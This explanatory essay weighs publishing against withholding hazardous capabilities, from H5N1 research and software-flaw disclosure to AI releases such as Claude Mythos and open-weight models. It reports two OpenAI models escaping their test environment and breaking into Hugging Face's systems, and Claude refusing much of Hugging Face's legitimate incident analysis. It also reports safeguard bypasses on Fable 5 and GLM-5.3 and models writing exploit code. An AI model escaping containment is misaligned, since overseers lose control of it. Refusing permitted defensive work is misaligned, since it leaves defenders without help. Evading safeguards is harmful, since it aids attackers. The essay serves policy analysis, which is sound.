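H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads from person to person. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin created versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu might spread in people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies. In December the US government's biosecurity advisers, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), recommended that *Science* and *Nature* leave key details out of the papers.

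CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that the board feared bioterrorism and an accidental release of the viruses. Supporters of full publication replied that health officials needed to know which genetic changes to look for in wild viruses. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that the journals agreed in principle to cut the details, but only if the government created a way to share them with researchers who needed them. In January 2012, flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in this type of work.

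In March the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its recommendation, supporting publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6 (NSABB, 2012). It judged that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse and cited new evidence that knowing specific mutations could improve international surveillance. In April the government agreed that both papers should appear in full, The Scientist reported, and the journals had published them by the end of June.

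No known attack or outbreak has resulted from these papers, but that is only weak evidence that publishing them was safe. Even if publication had created a one-in-a-thousand chance of a deliberate pandemic each year, the chance of avoiding one for 14 years would be almost 99 percent. The benefit is also hard to measure, because nobody knows how much worse surveillance would have been without the details.

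Since then, American policy has focused on which experiments to allow. The government introduced a review policy in March 2012, paused funding for some experiments from 2014 to 2017 and issued new rules in 2024. A presidential order in May 2025 called for stricter rules, and NIH suspended some projects the next month. On 28 July 2026 the White House released the policy that replaces the 2024 rules and bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research.

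The ban covers work that could seriously harm society and produces, or is likely to produce, any of seven outcomes, including making a disease agent spread more easily and making vaccines less effective against it (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). Researchers and their institutions must attest that their projects do not fall under the ban, and one independent board will review cases for all federal agencies.

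In *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), ASPR, the federal agency for health emergencies, says the policy is not meant to stop researchers from publishing. Preventing an experiment is easier than suppressing its results, but then nobody learns what the experiment might have taught. A microbiologists' society warns that the restrictions could hinder responses to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. The policy sets up a government group to monitor the use of AI in biology but does not ban AI from hazardous biological projects, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

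### Telling the software maker first

Software companies can usually fix a dangerous flaw by sending users a patch, a small correction to the program. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the company privately, then publishes the details after a deadline. This gives the company time to write a patch, and the deadline discourages it from ignoring the report.

Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, gives companies 90 days to patch a flaw before publishing the details. If a company releases a patch in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install it. Companies that need slightly longer to finish a patch may get an extra 14 days (Google Project Zero, 2019). The team's *90+30 policy* sets a seven-day deadline when attackers are already using a flaw.

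In July 2025 the team began a trial in which it announces the affected product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but withholds the technical details. Willis (2025), describing the trial for the team, wrote that it would also cover flaws found by Google's AI system Big Sleep. The announcements give users early notice, but they may also show attackers where to look, much as the absence of fission papers alerted Flerov.

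Schoen (2022), also of Project Zero, reports that in 2021 companies took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws Project Zero reported to them, down from about 80 three years earlier. Only one flaw went past the 90-day deadline and the extra 14 days. But Project Zero already had the 90-day deadline in the earlier period, so the deadline alone does not explain the improvement.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, provide better evidence. They found that once a flaw was public, the company was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a company had a constant 1 percent chance of releasing a patch each day, this would reduce the average wait from 100 days to about 40. They measured the effect of disclosure itself, so their result supports deadlines only indirectly.

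*Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a Shape of Code blog post using data from 2001 to 2003, found that companies fixed privately reported flaws sooner than public ones. This simple comparison can suggest that public disclosure slows fixes, but the likely reason for the difference is that researchers tended to report the most serious flaws privately, and companies fixed those first.

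The post concluded that, after adjusting for severity, privately reported flaws took 35 percent longer to fix, but this seems to be a misreading of the results. In the type of model used, a positive coefficient means a faster patch. On that reading, companies fixed privately reported flaws of average severity sooner in 2001 and 2002, and more slowly only in 2003. The model also fits the data poorly, so the post is weak evidence for or against the finding of Arora and colleagues.

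How publication affects attacks depends partly on its timing. Google (2015) argued that sophisticated attackers often already know about flaws in important products, in which case keeping quiet does little to protect users. But Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a study of 473 flaws that attackers had used. The study found that publishing working attack code before a patch existed gave criminals a head start and did not make companies fix flaws more urgently. One of the two organisations behind the study sells security products. The study also left out flaws that nobody had exploited, so it cannot show how often publication leads to an attack, but it does support waiting for a patch before publishing attack code.

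### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out when publication helps attackers and when it helps defenders. It helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway, so those who gain most are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. Publication helps defenders if they did not already have the knowledge, if it leads someone to find an effective defence, and if that defence can reach the people at risk without excessive cost.

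To see how these conditions combine, suppose a flaw would cause $100 million of damage if attackers knew about it and nobody had a defence. If the researcher says nothing, attackers have a 40 percent chance of finding it themselves, so the expected damage is $40 million. If the researcher publishes it, attackers will certainly know about it, but the company will also write a patch. If the patch protects 80 percent of users, the damage falls to $20 million. If it protects only half of them, the damage is $50 million, which is worse than if the researcher had said nothing. Coordinated disclosure can lead to less damage than either choice, because many users install the patch before attackers learn the details.

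Shevlane and Dafoe compare several fields in which defences differ:

| Published knowledge | Available defence | Benefit to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | A patch, often within weeks, that can install automatically | High |
| A way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one | Replacing the whole lock system, building by building | Low |
| How to make a virus that is hard to vaccinate against | None that is reliable | Low |
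| How to make nuclear weapons | Almost none | Very low |

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing AI research often helps defenders less than disclosing software flaws does, because many misuses of AI exploit social habits. In one case, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. People rely on voices to recognise one another, and no software update can change that habit. Tools that detect AI-generated material may help, but attackers can train their systems to evade them. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would increase harm from misuse in a significant fraction of cases. Their analysis leaves out the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress, which could outweigh that harm.

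Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common argument among researchers that withholding a result is pointless because another group will soon publish it. They say researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Joliot's situation in 1939 shows why that is hard to put into practice. A laboratory that withholds its results while others publish loses credit and funding, and the knowledge still gets out. Breit's committee reduced this problem by having journals apply the same rule to everyone and offering authors a way to keep credit for their discoveries.

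## How AI capabilities have been released and withheld

In February 2019 OpenAI, the American company that later made ChatGPT, announced GPT-2, a language model that it considered too risky to release in full. GPT-2 could continue almost any passage in plausible English. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, but OpenAI released only a version less than a tenth of that size. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people might use the full model to write fake news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others online.

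OpenAI published bigger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, reporting no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then the restriction protected very little, because two computer scientists from Brown University had published a model of the same size in August, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. Far more capable models followed, and by November 2026 the programmer Willison (2026) was running one with 27 billion parameters on his laptop. The machine-written spam and impersonation that OpenAI had foreseen did become common, but people mostly produced them with later models, as OpenAI's model was too weak to cause much misuse.

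### AlphaFold 2 and its free database

AlphaFold, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, is the AI system whose history most resembles that of a new medicine, although it only gives researchers information they need to find treatments. Proteins carry out most functions in living cells, and each one folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Determining one shape in a laboratory often took a year or more. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the protein's chemical sequence.

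DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, easily won an international contest in November 2020, but DeepMind published no code for more than seven months. During that time, a team at the University of Washington used the little that DeepMind had revealed to build RoseTTAFold, a similar but less accurate system. Both groups published their methods on 15 July 2021, and DeepMind released its code. A week later, DeepMind and a European research institute opened a free database of about 350,000 predicted structures, which grew to more than 200 million by July 2022. DeepMind at first barred commercial use of the model's parameters but dropped that condition in early 2022.

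Most researchers never had to run the model, because anyone with a web browser could look up a structure in the AlphaFold Protein Database. According to *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025), more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used the database, including more than a million in low- and middle-income countries. TechBriefly (2026) reports similar numbers for February 2026, when the database had grown to 240 million predictions. The database now also includes structures from other research groups, including some for the parasites that cause sleeping sickness and leishmaniasis. These diseases attract little commercial research because most of their patients are poor.

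Hassabis and colleagues cite an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 percent more new experimental structures. Clinical articles were also twice as likely to cite research linked to AlphaFold 2 as to cite typical work in structural biology. The most productive laboratories may have adopted the tool first, which would exaggerate its effect, and a citation in a clinical article does not show that any patient was treated. There is no reliable estimate of how many lives AlphaFold has saved. A new drug needs years of trials, so most medicines that began with an AlphaFold structure would not be on sale yet.

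### AlphaFold 3 and the open copies

DeepMind restricted access to AlphaFold 3 more tightly. It described the method in *Nature* on 8 May 2024 without releasing the code. This version also predicts how proteins attach to DNA and to the small molecules that make up most drugs, so it is worth more to drug companies. Researchers could use the model only through a free website, AlphaFold Server, which prohibited commercial work, allowed ten predictions a day at first and accepted only a short list of small molecules.

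DeepMind initially withheld AlphaFold 3's code, largely for commercial reasons. Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, was using the model in its own work, and DeepMind said it had to balance scientists' access against that business. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter objecting that they could neither check the results nor build on them. DeepMind then promised to release the code within six months, and did so on 11 November 2024. Academics could apply for the weights if they agreed not to use them commercially.

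Other groups had already begun to rebuild the model from the published description:

| Date | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | AlphaFold 3, through a website | Non-commercial users, up to a daily limit |
| September 2024 | Chai-1, from the American startup Chai Discovery | Anyone through a website; at first, only non-commercial users could run their own copy |
| November 2024 | AlphaFold 3's code and weights | Anyone for non-commercial work with the code; approved academics with the weights |
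| November 2024 | Boltz-1, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Anyone, including companies |
| October 2025 | An early version of OpenFold3, from a research consortium | Anyone, including companies |

A company that wanted to run such a model on its own computers, without limits on its use, therefore waited about six months and then got it from MIT instead of DeepMind. The makers of these copies reported accuracy close to AlphaFold 3's. They also had to spend time and computing power rebuilding something that already existed, which open release would have made unnecessary.

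AlphaFold Server had made more than 8 million predictions for thousands of researchers by November 2025, according to Hassabis and colleagues. The older database reached far more people, but looking up a finished structure is easier than requesting a new one, so the terms of access explain only part of the difference. Academics still need DeepMind's approval to get AlphaFold 3's weights. Isomorphic has since developed a more advanced drug design engine, which it keeps for its own projects and partners.

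### A diagnostic system still in testing

Microsoft's MAI-DxO could help patients more directly than AlphaFold. It organises existing language models into a virtual panel of doctors that asks questions, orders tests, tracks their cost and makes a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published in *Science* on 22 October, that compared the system with generalist physicians on simulated cases.

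MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 percent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians who could consult reference materials diagnosed 36 percent. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80 percent and physicians scored 47 percent. The patients were simulated, so these results don't measure how many people would live longer because of better diagnoses.

Microsoft first described MAI-DxO in June 2025 and said it needed evidence from real clinics before any broader release. The October study did not supply that evidence, and publishing it did not give doctors or patients access to the system. It is unclear whether any clinic uses MAI-DxO in routine care. Other developers can build a similar system, because Microsoft published the general method and it works with several companies' models. A hospital would still have to test the copy on real patients and satisfy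 medical regulators.

### Claude Mythos goes to selected defenders

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Automated tests had run the line of code containing the FFmpeg flaw five million times without detecting it.

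Anthropic feared that attackers would use such a model before companies could fix their software. It therefore gave access to 11 named organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

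Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, joined the project in June. They included suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need tools this powerful. Even if the number were only 200,000, 200 organisations would be 0.1 percent of it. The share of the public who benefited was much larger, because Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others rely on. It estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people.

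On 9 June Anthropic released the next version of the model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone but had safeguards that blocked dangerous hacking requests, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that, just before this release, Anthropic found that Mythos could write code exploiting an already public Windows flaw in only 31 minutes.

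Anthropic has kept separate public and restricted forms in later versions. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, explains that the two are the same model and that organisations doing security or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, confirms that Mythos 5.2 is not generally available. Approved users pay $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview. The public can use the same model, as Fable 5.2, for most other work, but its safeguards also block some legitimate requests.

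### Many flaws found, few repaired

In its first weeks the project found more than 10,000 flaws that Anthropic or its partners rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

Companies like Mozilla can repair their own code. Open-source software, which anyone may copy and modify, often depends on a few volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and reported flaws privately to the maintainers under coordinated disclosure. Anthropic (2026) tracks the results on a public dashboard, and Openwall (2026), a security site, recorded its figures for 22 May:

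| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number still unpatched almost tripled. Maintainers patched 532 flaws in those 164 days, or just over three a day. At that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even with no new reports. The backlog may be somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because Anthropic does not hear about every patch and some of the reports it sends without outside review are mistaken, but even a patched flaw remains a risk to users who have not installed the patch.

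Checking the model's findings takes skilled people as well. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 94 percent of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they had no time to write patches. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws take two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include flaws that have been patched.

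Outsiders doubt some of Anthropic's numbers. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the company's published records after nearly five months. Claude rated 91.5 percent of the flaws high or critical, but maintainers who assessed the same flaws rated only 51.3 percent that severe. The dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, but the detailed records showed 202. Of five flaws reported in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, one was a real vulnerability, one was a harmless bug and three were false alarms. Garrity works for a company that sells information about software flaws, but anyone can compare the same records. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, also found the data suspicious and criticised Anthropic for withholding details.

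Even so, many of the flaws were real. Epoch AI, a research group, found a spike in publicly disclosed flaws at 21 major technology organisations in 2026 and thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains part of it. The restriction gave defenders a head start in finding flaws, but a shortage of people to repair them limited the benefit of that head start.

### How soon rivals caught up

The head start was short. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of expert-level security tasks, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 also became the second model, after Mythos, to complete a simulated attack on a company's network. The Decoder's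 *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that nobody was defending that network, so the simulation doesn't show that either model could break into a well-protected company.

Anthropic reported in a May update that Mythos Preview was still the strongest model on two tests of writing attack code. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have similar models within six to 12 months. At least one rival was already close to that level. In late June, OpenAI reported that its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview on one of the two tests while producing about a third as much text.

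R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, matched some of Mythos's findings within weeks by running older open-weight models, which anyone can download, on the same software. Anthropic had already announced those findings, and reproducing a known result is easier than finding an unknown flaw. R Street campaigns against restrictions on open models, so its account probably favours them, but like the UK results, it suggests that the capability was spreading quickly.

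### The US government intervenes

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on advanced AI. Fortune (2026) reports that the order directed agencies to set up a framework in which companies could voluntarily give the government early access to powerful models, for up to 30 days before a wider release. Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world.

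Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented because it applied export controls to AI models and their online use. A Harvard Law Review blog essay notes that the law had not settled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a prompt from abroad. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

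In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause seems to have been a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the administration's view that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of Mythos.

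Anthropic disputed this in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company says the technique got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When it gave other models the same tasks, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and all eight models it tested, including one of its own small models, could write the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but its claim is specific enough for others to check. The administration's public statements offered less detail, and S&P Global (2026) reports that other agencies did not formally review the decision.

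The restriction ended in stages:

- **26 June:** The Commerce Department let a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that talks had "yielded significant progress".
- **30 June:** The department lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, as Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, also reports.
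- **1 July:** Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide.

Anthropic had by then added a safeguard that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. It also refused harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to its most powerful models, share information about ways around its safeguards and provide computing power for government research. During the suspension, organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to defend their systems lost access to it for at least two weeks.

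OpenAI faced a softer restriction on GPT-5.6. It had planned to release the model widely, but on 26 June it offered it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the government had asked for this and that OpenAI did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". The government was concerned about cybersecurity. In OpenAI's tests, the model had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not produced a complete working attack without help. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI set the general release for 9 July, about two weeks after the limited preview began.

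### Models that anyone can download

On 13 June, the day after Anthropic switched off its two models, the Chinese company Zhipu released the weights of GLM 5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, including commercially. R Street reports that the model performed within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the cost, and came close to them in tests of how well it finds software flaws. Users of Russian-language hacking forums were soon discussing how to remove its safety controls. Zhipu could not switch off their copies the way Anthropic had switched off Fable 5.

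Other companies released open-weight models later in the year. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) mentions that Kimi K3 had designed a chip for running a small AI model. In late October, the French company Mistral released Large 4, which has a trillion parameters (*Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, The Next Web, 2026).

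Few people can run a trillion-parameter model themselves. At one byte per parameter, it needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory, or at least 13 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most people will therefore use the largest open models through a company that hosts them. Unlike customers of an ordinary hosted model, they can choose among several hosts, and no single company can end access for everyone.

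Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model, on 1 December as an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo completed 65 percent of tasks on Amazon's own programming test, compared with 85 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. Ergo would therefore cost about an eighth as much per completed task. A newer Kimi model, K3.1 Pro, beat Ergo on two programming tests.

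Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones depend on what researchers compare. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months, using an index that combines many tests. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, which include most of the strongest open ones, had trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023. Both estimates predate all the models described here, so they are only a rough guide to the gap at the end of 2026. The lag can be shorter for a single skill. GLM 5.2, which scored well on tests of finding flaws, appeared 67 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, though it may not have matched everything Mythos did.

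### China's draft export controls

Many of the strongest open models come from China, so their future supply depends partly on the Chinese government. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and large computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, the same kind of access that the American order in June had restricted.

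The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or scientific papers, so people abroad could keep using models they have already downloaded. Later open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). If the draft becomes law and its list covers a future Kimi or GLM model, the developer might need a licence before publishing the weights abroad.

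## Which parts of the historical record apply to AI

Under China's draft export controls, the government would decide which AI models developers may publish. The American government and several companies already faced similar decisions in 2026. People on both sides of the debate compare AI with medicines, seat belts or open-source software, but these comparisons support some of their premises much better than others.

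### The argument for openness

The case for openness has three premises:

1. Restricting a capability delays its benefits.
2. Independent users find valuable uses that the owner would not pursue.
3. Rivals will soon match the capability, so restricting it prevents little harm.

HIV medicines are the clearest evidence that restriction can delay benefits, because patents kept prices far above what most patients could pay. But nearly half of diarrhoea cases still go without oral rehydration salts, which anyone is free to copy. Medical AI may also face obstacles other than restricted access. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate when first tested, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms, so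 releasing it sooner would not have helped those patients.

Still, hospitals cannot start testing a model until they have it, so a six-month restriction can delay its benefits by six months even if testing is the slowest step. Giving hospitals early access for trials would avoid much of that delay. Gilead did something similar when it licensed lenacapavir to generic makers eight months before American regulators approved it for HIV prevention.

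Good historical evidence supports the premise about independent users. American chemists patented 20 to 25 percent more in the affected fields after the US government licensed confiscated German patents. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples from AI. A broadcaster in northern New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market. East African farmers photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that works on their phone without a signal.

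However, models that fit on a phone are far less capable than the strongest ones, and few people want to restrict them. The strongest models are also harder to run. Mozilla, which favours openness, found in a survey of developers that open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The most common difficulty was the cost of computing.

Recent measurements support the premise about rivals. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that, since January, open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the time from when a closed model first reached a given score to the release of an open model that matched it. The gap was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo. The R Street Institute says the Japanese company Sakana AI reported matching Mythos with a system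 that coordinates several models.

Other comparisons show longer gaps. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found one in hacking and related skills. *How far behind are open models?* put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private results may be more reliable because developers cannot train their models on the questions. These estimates start from a closed model's public release, and its developer may have been using it for weeks by then.

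A lag of a few months makes restriction temporary, but not necessarily useless. Rivals also have to choose to publish. If every laboratory releases its work because it expects the others to, as Joliot's team partly did in 1939, the expectation is self-fulfilling.

Many companies add that openness makes AI safer. Microsoft and more than 200 other companies and organisations signed the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026). They argue that open weights lower costs, protect customers from dependence on one supplier and let many people find and fix flaws. They also point out that closed models can be breached or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. Some signatories, such as the chip makers NVIDIA and AMD, earn money when more people run models. But OpenAI and Google, which keep their strongest models closed, also signed.

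The claim that openness helps people find flaws is only partly convincing. Anyone could inspect the source code of OpenBSD and FFmpeg, yet each contained a serious flaw for more than 15 years before Mythos found it. Model weights are even harder to inspect, because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary code.

### The argument for restriction

The opposing case also has three premises:

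1. Some uses of the capability harm people who never agreed to the risk.
2. Nobody can recall published weights.
3. A delay gives defenders time to prepare.

Most of the historical inventions posed little danger to third parties. The closest parallels to AI are smallpox inoculation, which infected bystanders, and published software flaws. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Zhipu released in August. The researchers gave the model security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. With $1,000 of computing, the model used them to work out how to attack the browser. An attacker could have used this attack to steal passwords from anyone who opened a malicious web page.

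In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but they acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders.

Safeguards can leave defenders worse equipped than attackers, who can choose a model without them. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), two OpenAI models escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When Hugging Face investigated, Claude refused much of the work because its safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. Hugging Face then used a version of GLM-5.2, an open model, which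 helped it work out what had happened.

Both sides accept that published weights cannot be recalled, and the July letter says so. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models have "no undo button". It adds that licence terms are hard to enforce and that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they adapt it. By contrast, Cutter was able to withdraw its polio vaccine 15 days after it went on sale.

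The best reply is that old models become less dangerous as defences improve. Few people still worry about GPT-2, and a patched computer resists an attack that worked a year earlier. This is less reassuring for biological weapons, because people cannot install a patch against a new virus. A developer that withholds a model can still publish it later, which is a reason to wait when the danger is unclear, but a later release won't help people who die during the delay.

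Delaying wider release helps only if defenders use the time to fix flaws. The restricted release of Mythos gave them a head start in finding flaws, but by November open-source maintainers were known to have patched only 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported.

### How AI differs from earlier inventions

| | HIV pills | mRNA vaccine | Hosted AI | Open-weight AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of copying | Easy for a drug company | Hard | Rivals must train their own model | Anyone can copy the files |
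| Know-how needed | Testing and long-term care | Specialised production | Little for ordinary use | Skill in running and adapting it |
| Cost of one more user | Under $45 a year | A dose and its delivery | Computing for each request | Computing, on the user's or a host's machines |
| Potential for misuse | Almost none | Almost none | Serious, but the developer can monitor use | Serious, and nobody can monitor every copy |
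| Reversibility | Makers can stop sales | Makers can stop sales | The developer can end access | Copies stay in circulation |
| Who pays | Mostly donors and governments | Mostly governments | Customers and investors | The developer pays for training, users for running it |

Open weights avoid the problem that limited Moderna's patent promise, because a person who downloads them gets the finished product, not just permission to make it. The model can also provide know-how, which could help a nurse in a remote clinic or someone trying to make a weapon.

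Providing AI to one more person is also cheap, and has become much cheaper. Mozilla reports that the lowest price for using a model as capable as GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or more than 98 percent. The price of HIV treatment has fallen by a similar proportion since 1996. Competition probably contributed in both cases, but better chips and more efficient models also lowered the price of AI, and the newest models still cost far more.

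Training a leading model is expensive, and a developer that gives away the weights has to recover the cost some other way, as Volvo did by selling cars. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that closed developers lose income when people choose open models, which may discourage investment. The incentive argument for patents therefore applies to AI too, but nobody has measured how much research would disappear if leading models were open.

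### Selling the service and keeping the instrument

A company that offers hosted access to an AI model sells the service and keeps the instrument, as the Chamberlen family did with the forceps. A Chamberlen could attend only one birth at a time, so most women could not benefit while the family kept the forceps to itself. A hosted model can serve millions of people at once, and its developer can charge little or nothing. The forceps are therefore a poor guide to how many people a closed AI model will reach.

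They are a better guide to what customers lack. A family that hired a Chamberlen could not examine the forceps, improve them or call another surgeon who had them. Users of a hosted model depend on its owner in similar ways:

- **Independence:** The owner decides which requests to refuse, as Hugging Face discovered during its investigation. It can also raise the price or forbid commercial use, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold Server.
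- **Inspection:** Outside researchers cannot study the weights to find out why a model gives a false answer, or whether it has hidden faults.
- **Modification:** Customers can adapt a hosted model only as far as the owner allows, which may rule out a language or disease with few paying users.
- **Secure supply:** A model can disappear without warning. The American order of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, and R Street argues that such shutdowns push foreign users towards Chinese alternatives.

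Brookings adds that some machines cannot rely on a distant data centre. A rescue drone, for example, may need to react within milliseconds or work without a connection.

Open weights do not solve all of these problems. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included enough information about the training data to meet the formal definition of open-source AI. Outsiders can study these models but cannot rebuild them from scratch.

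An owner could secure supply without publishing the weights by licensing them to several hosting companies, as Toronto licensed several insulin makers. That would protect customers if one host failed or raised its prices. It would not have helped in June, because the government's order covered the models themselves.

### Sharing safety methods without sharing the model

Volvo could let rivals copy its seat belt and still compete with them on everything else. An AI developer can publish how it tests or controls a model while keeping the weights private. The case for sharing safety methods is strong because an accident at a company that lacks them can harm people who have never used its products.

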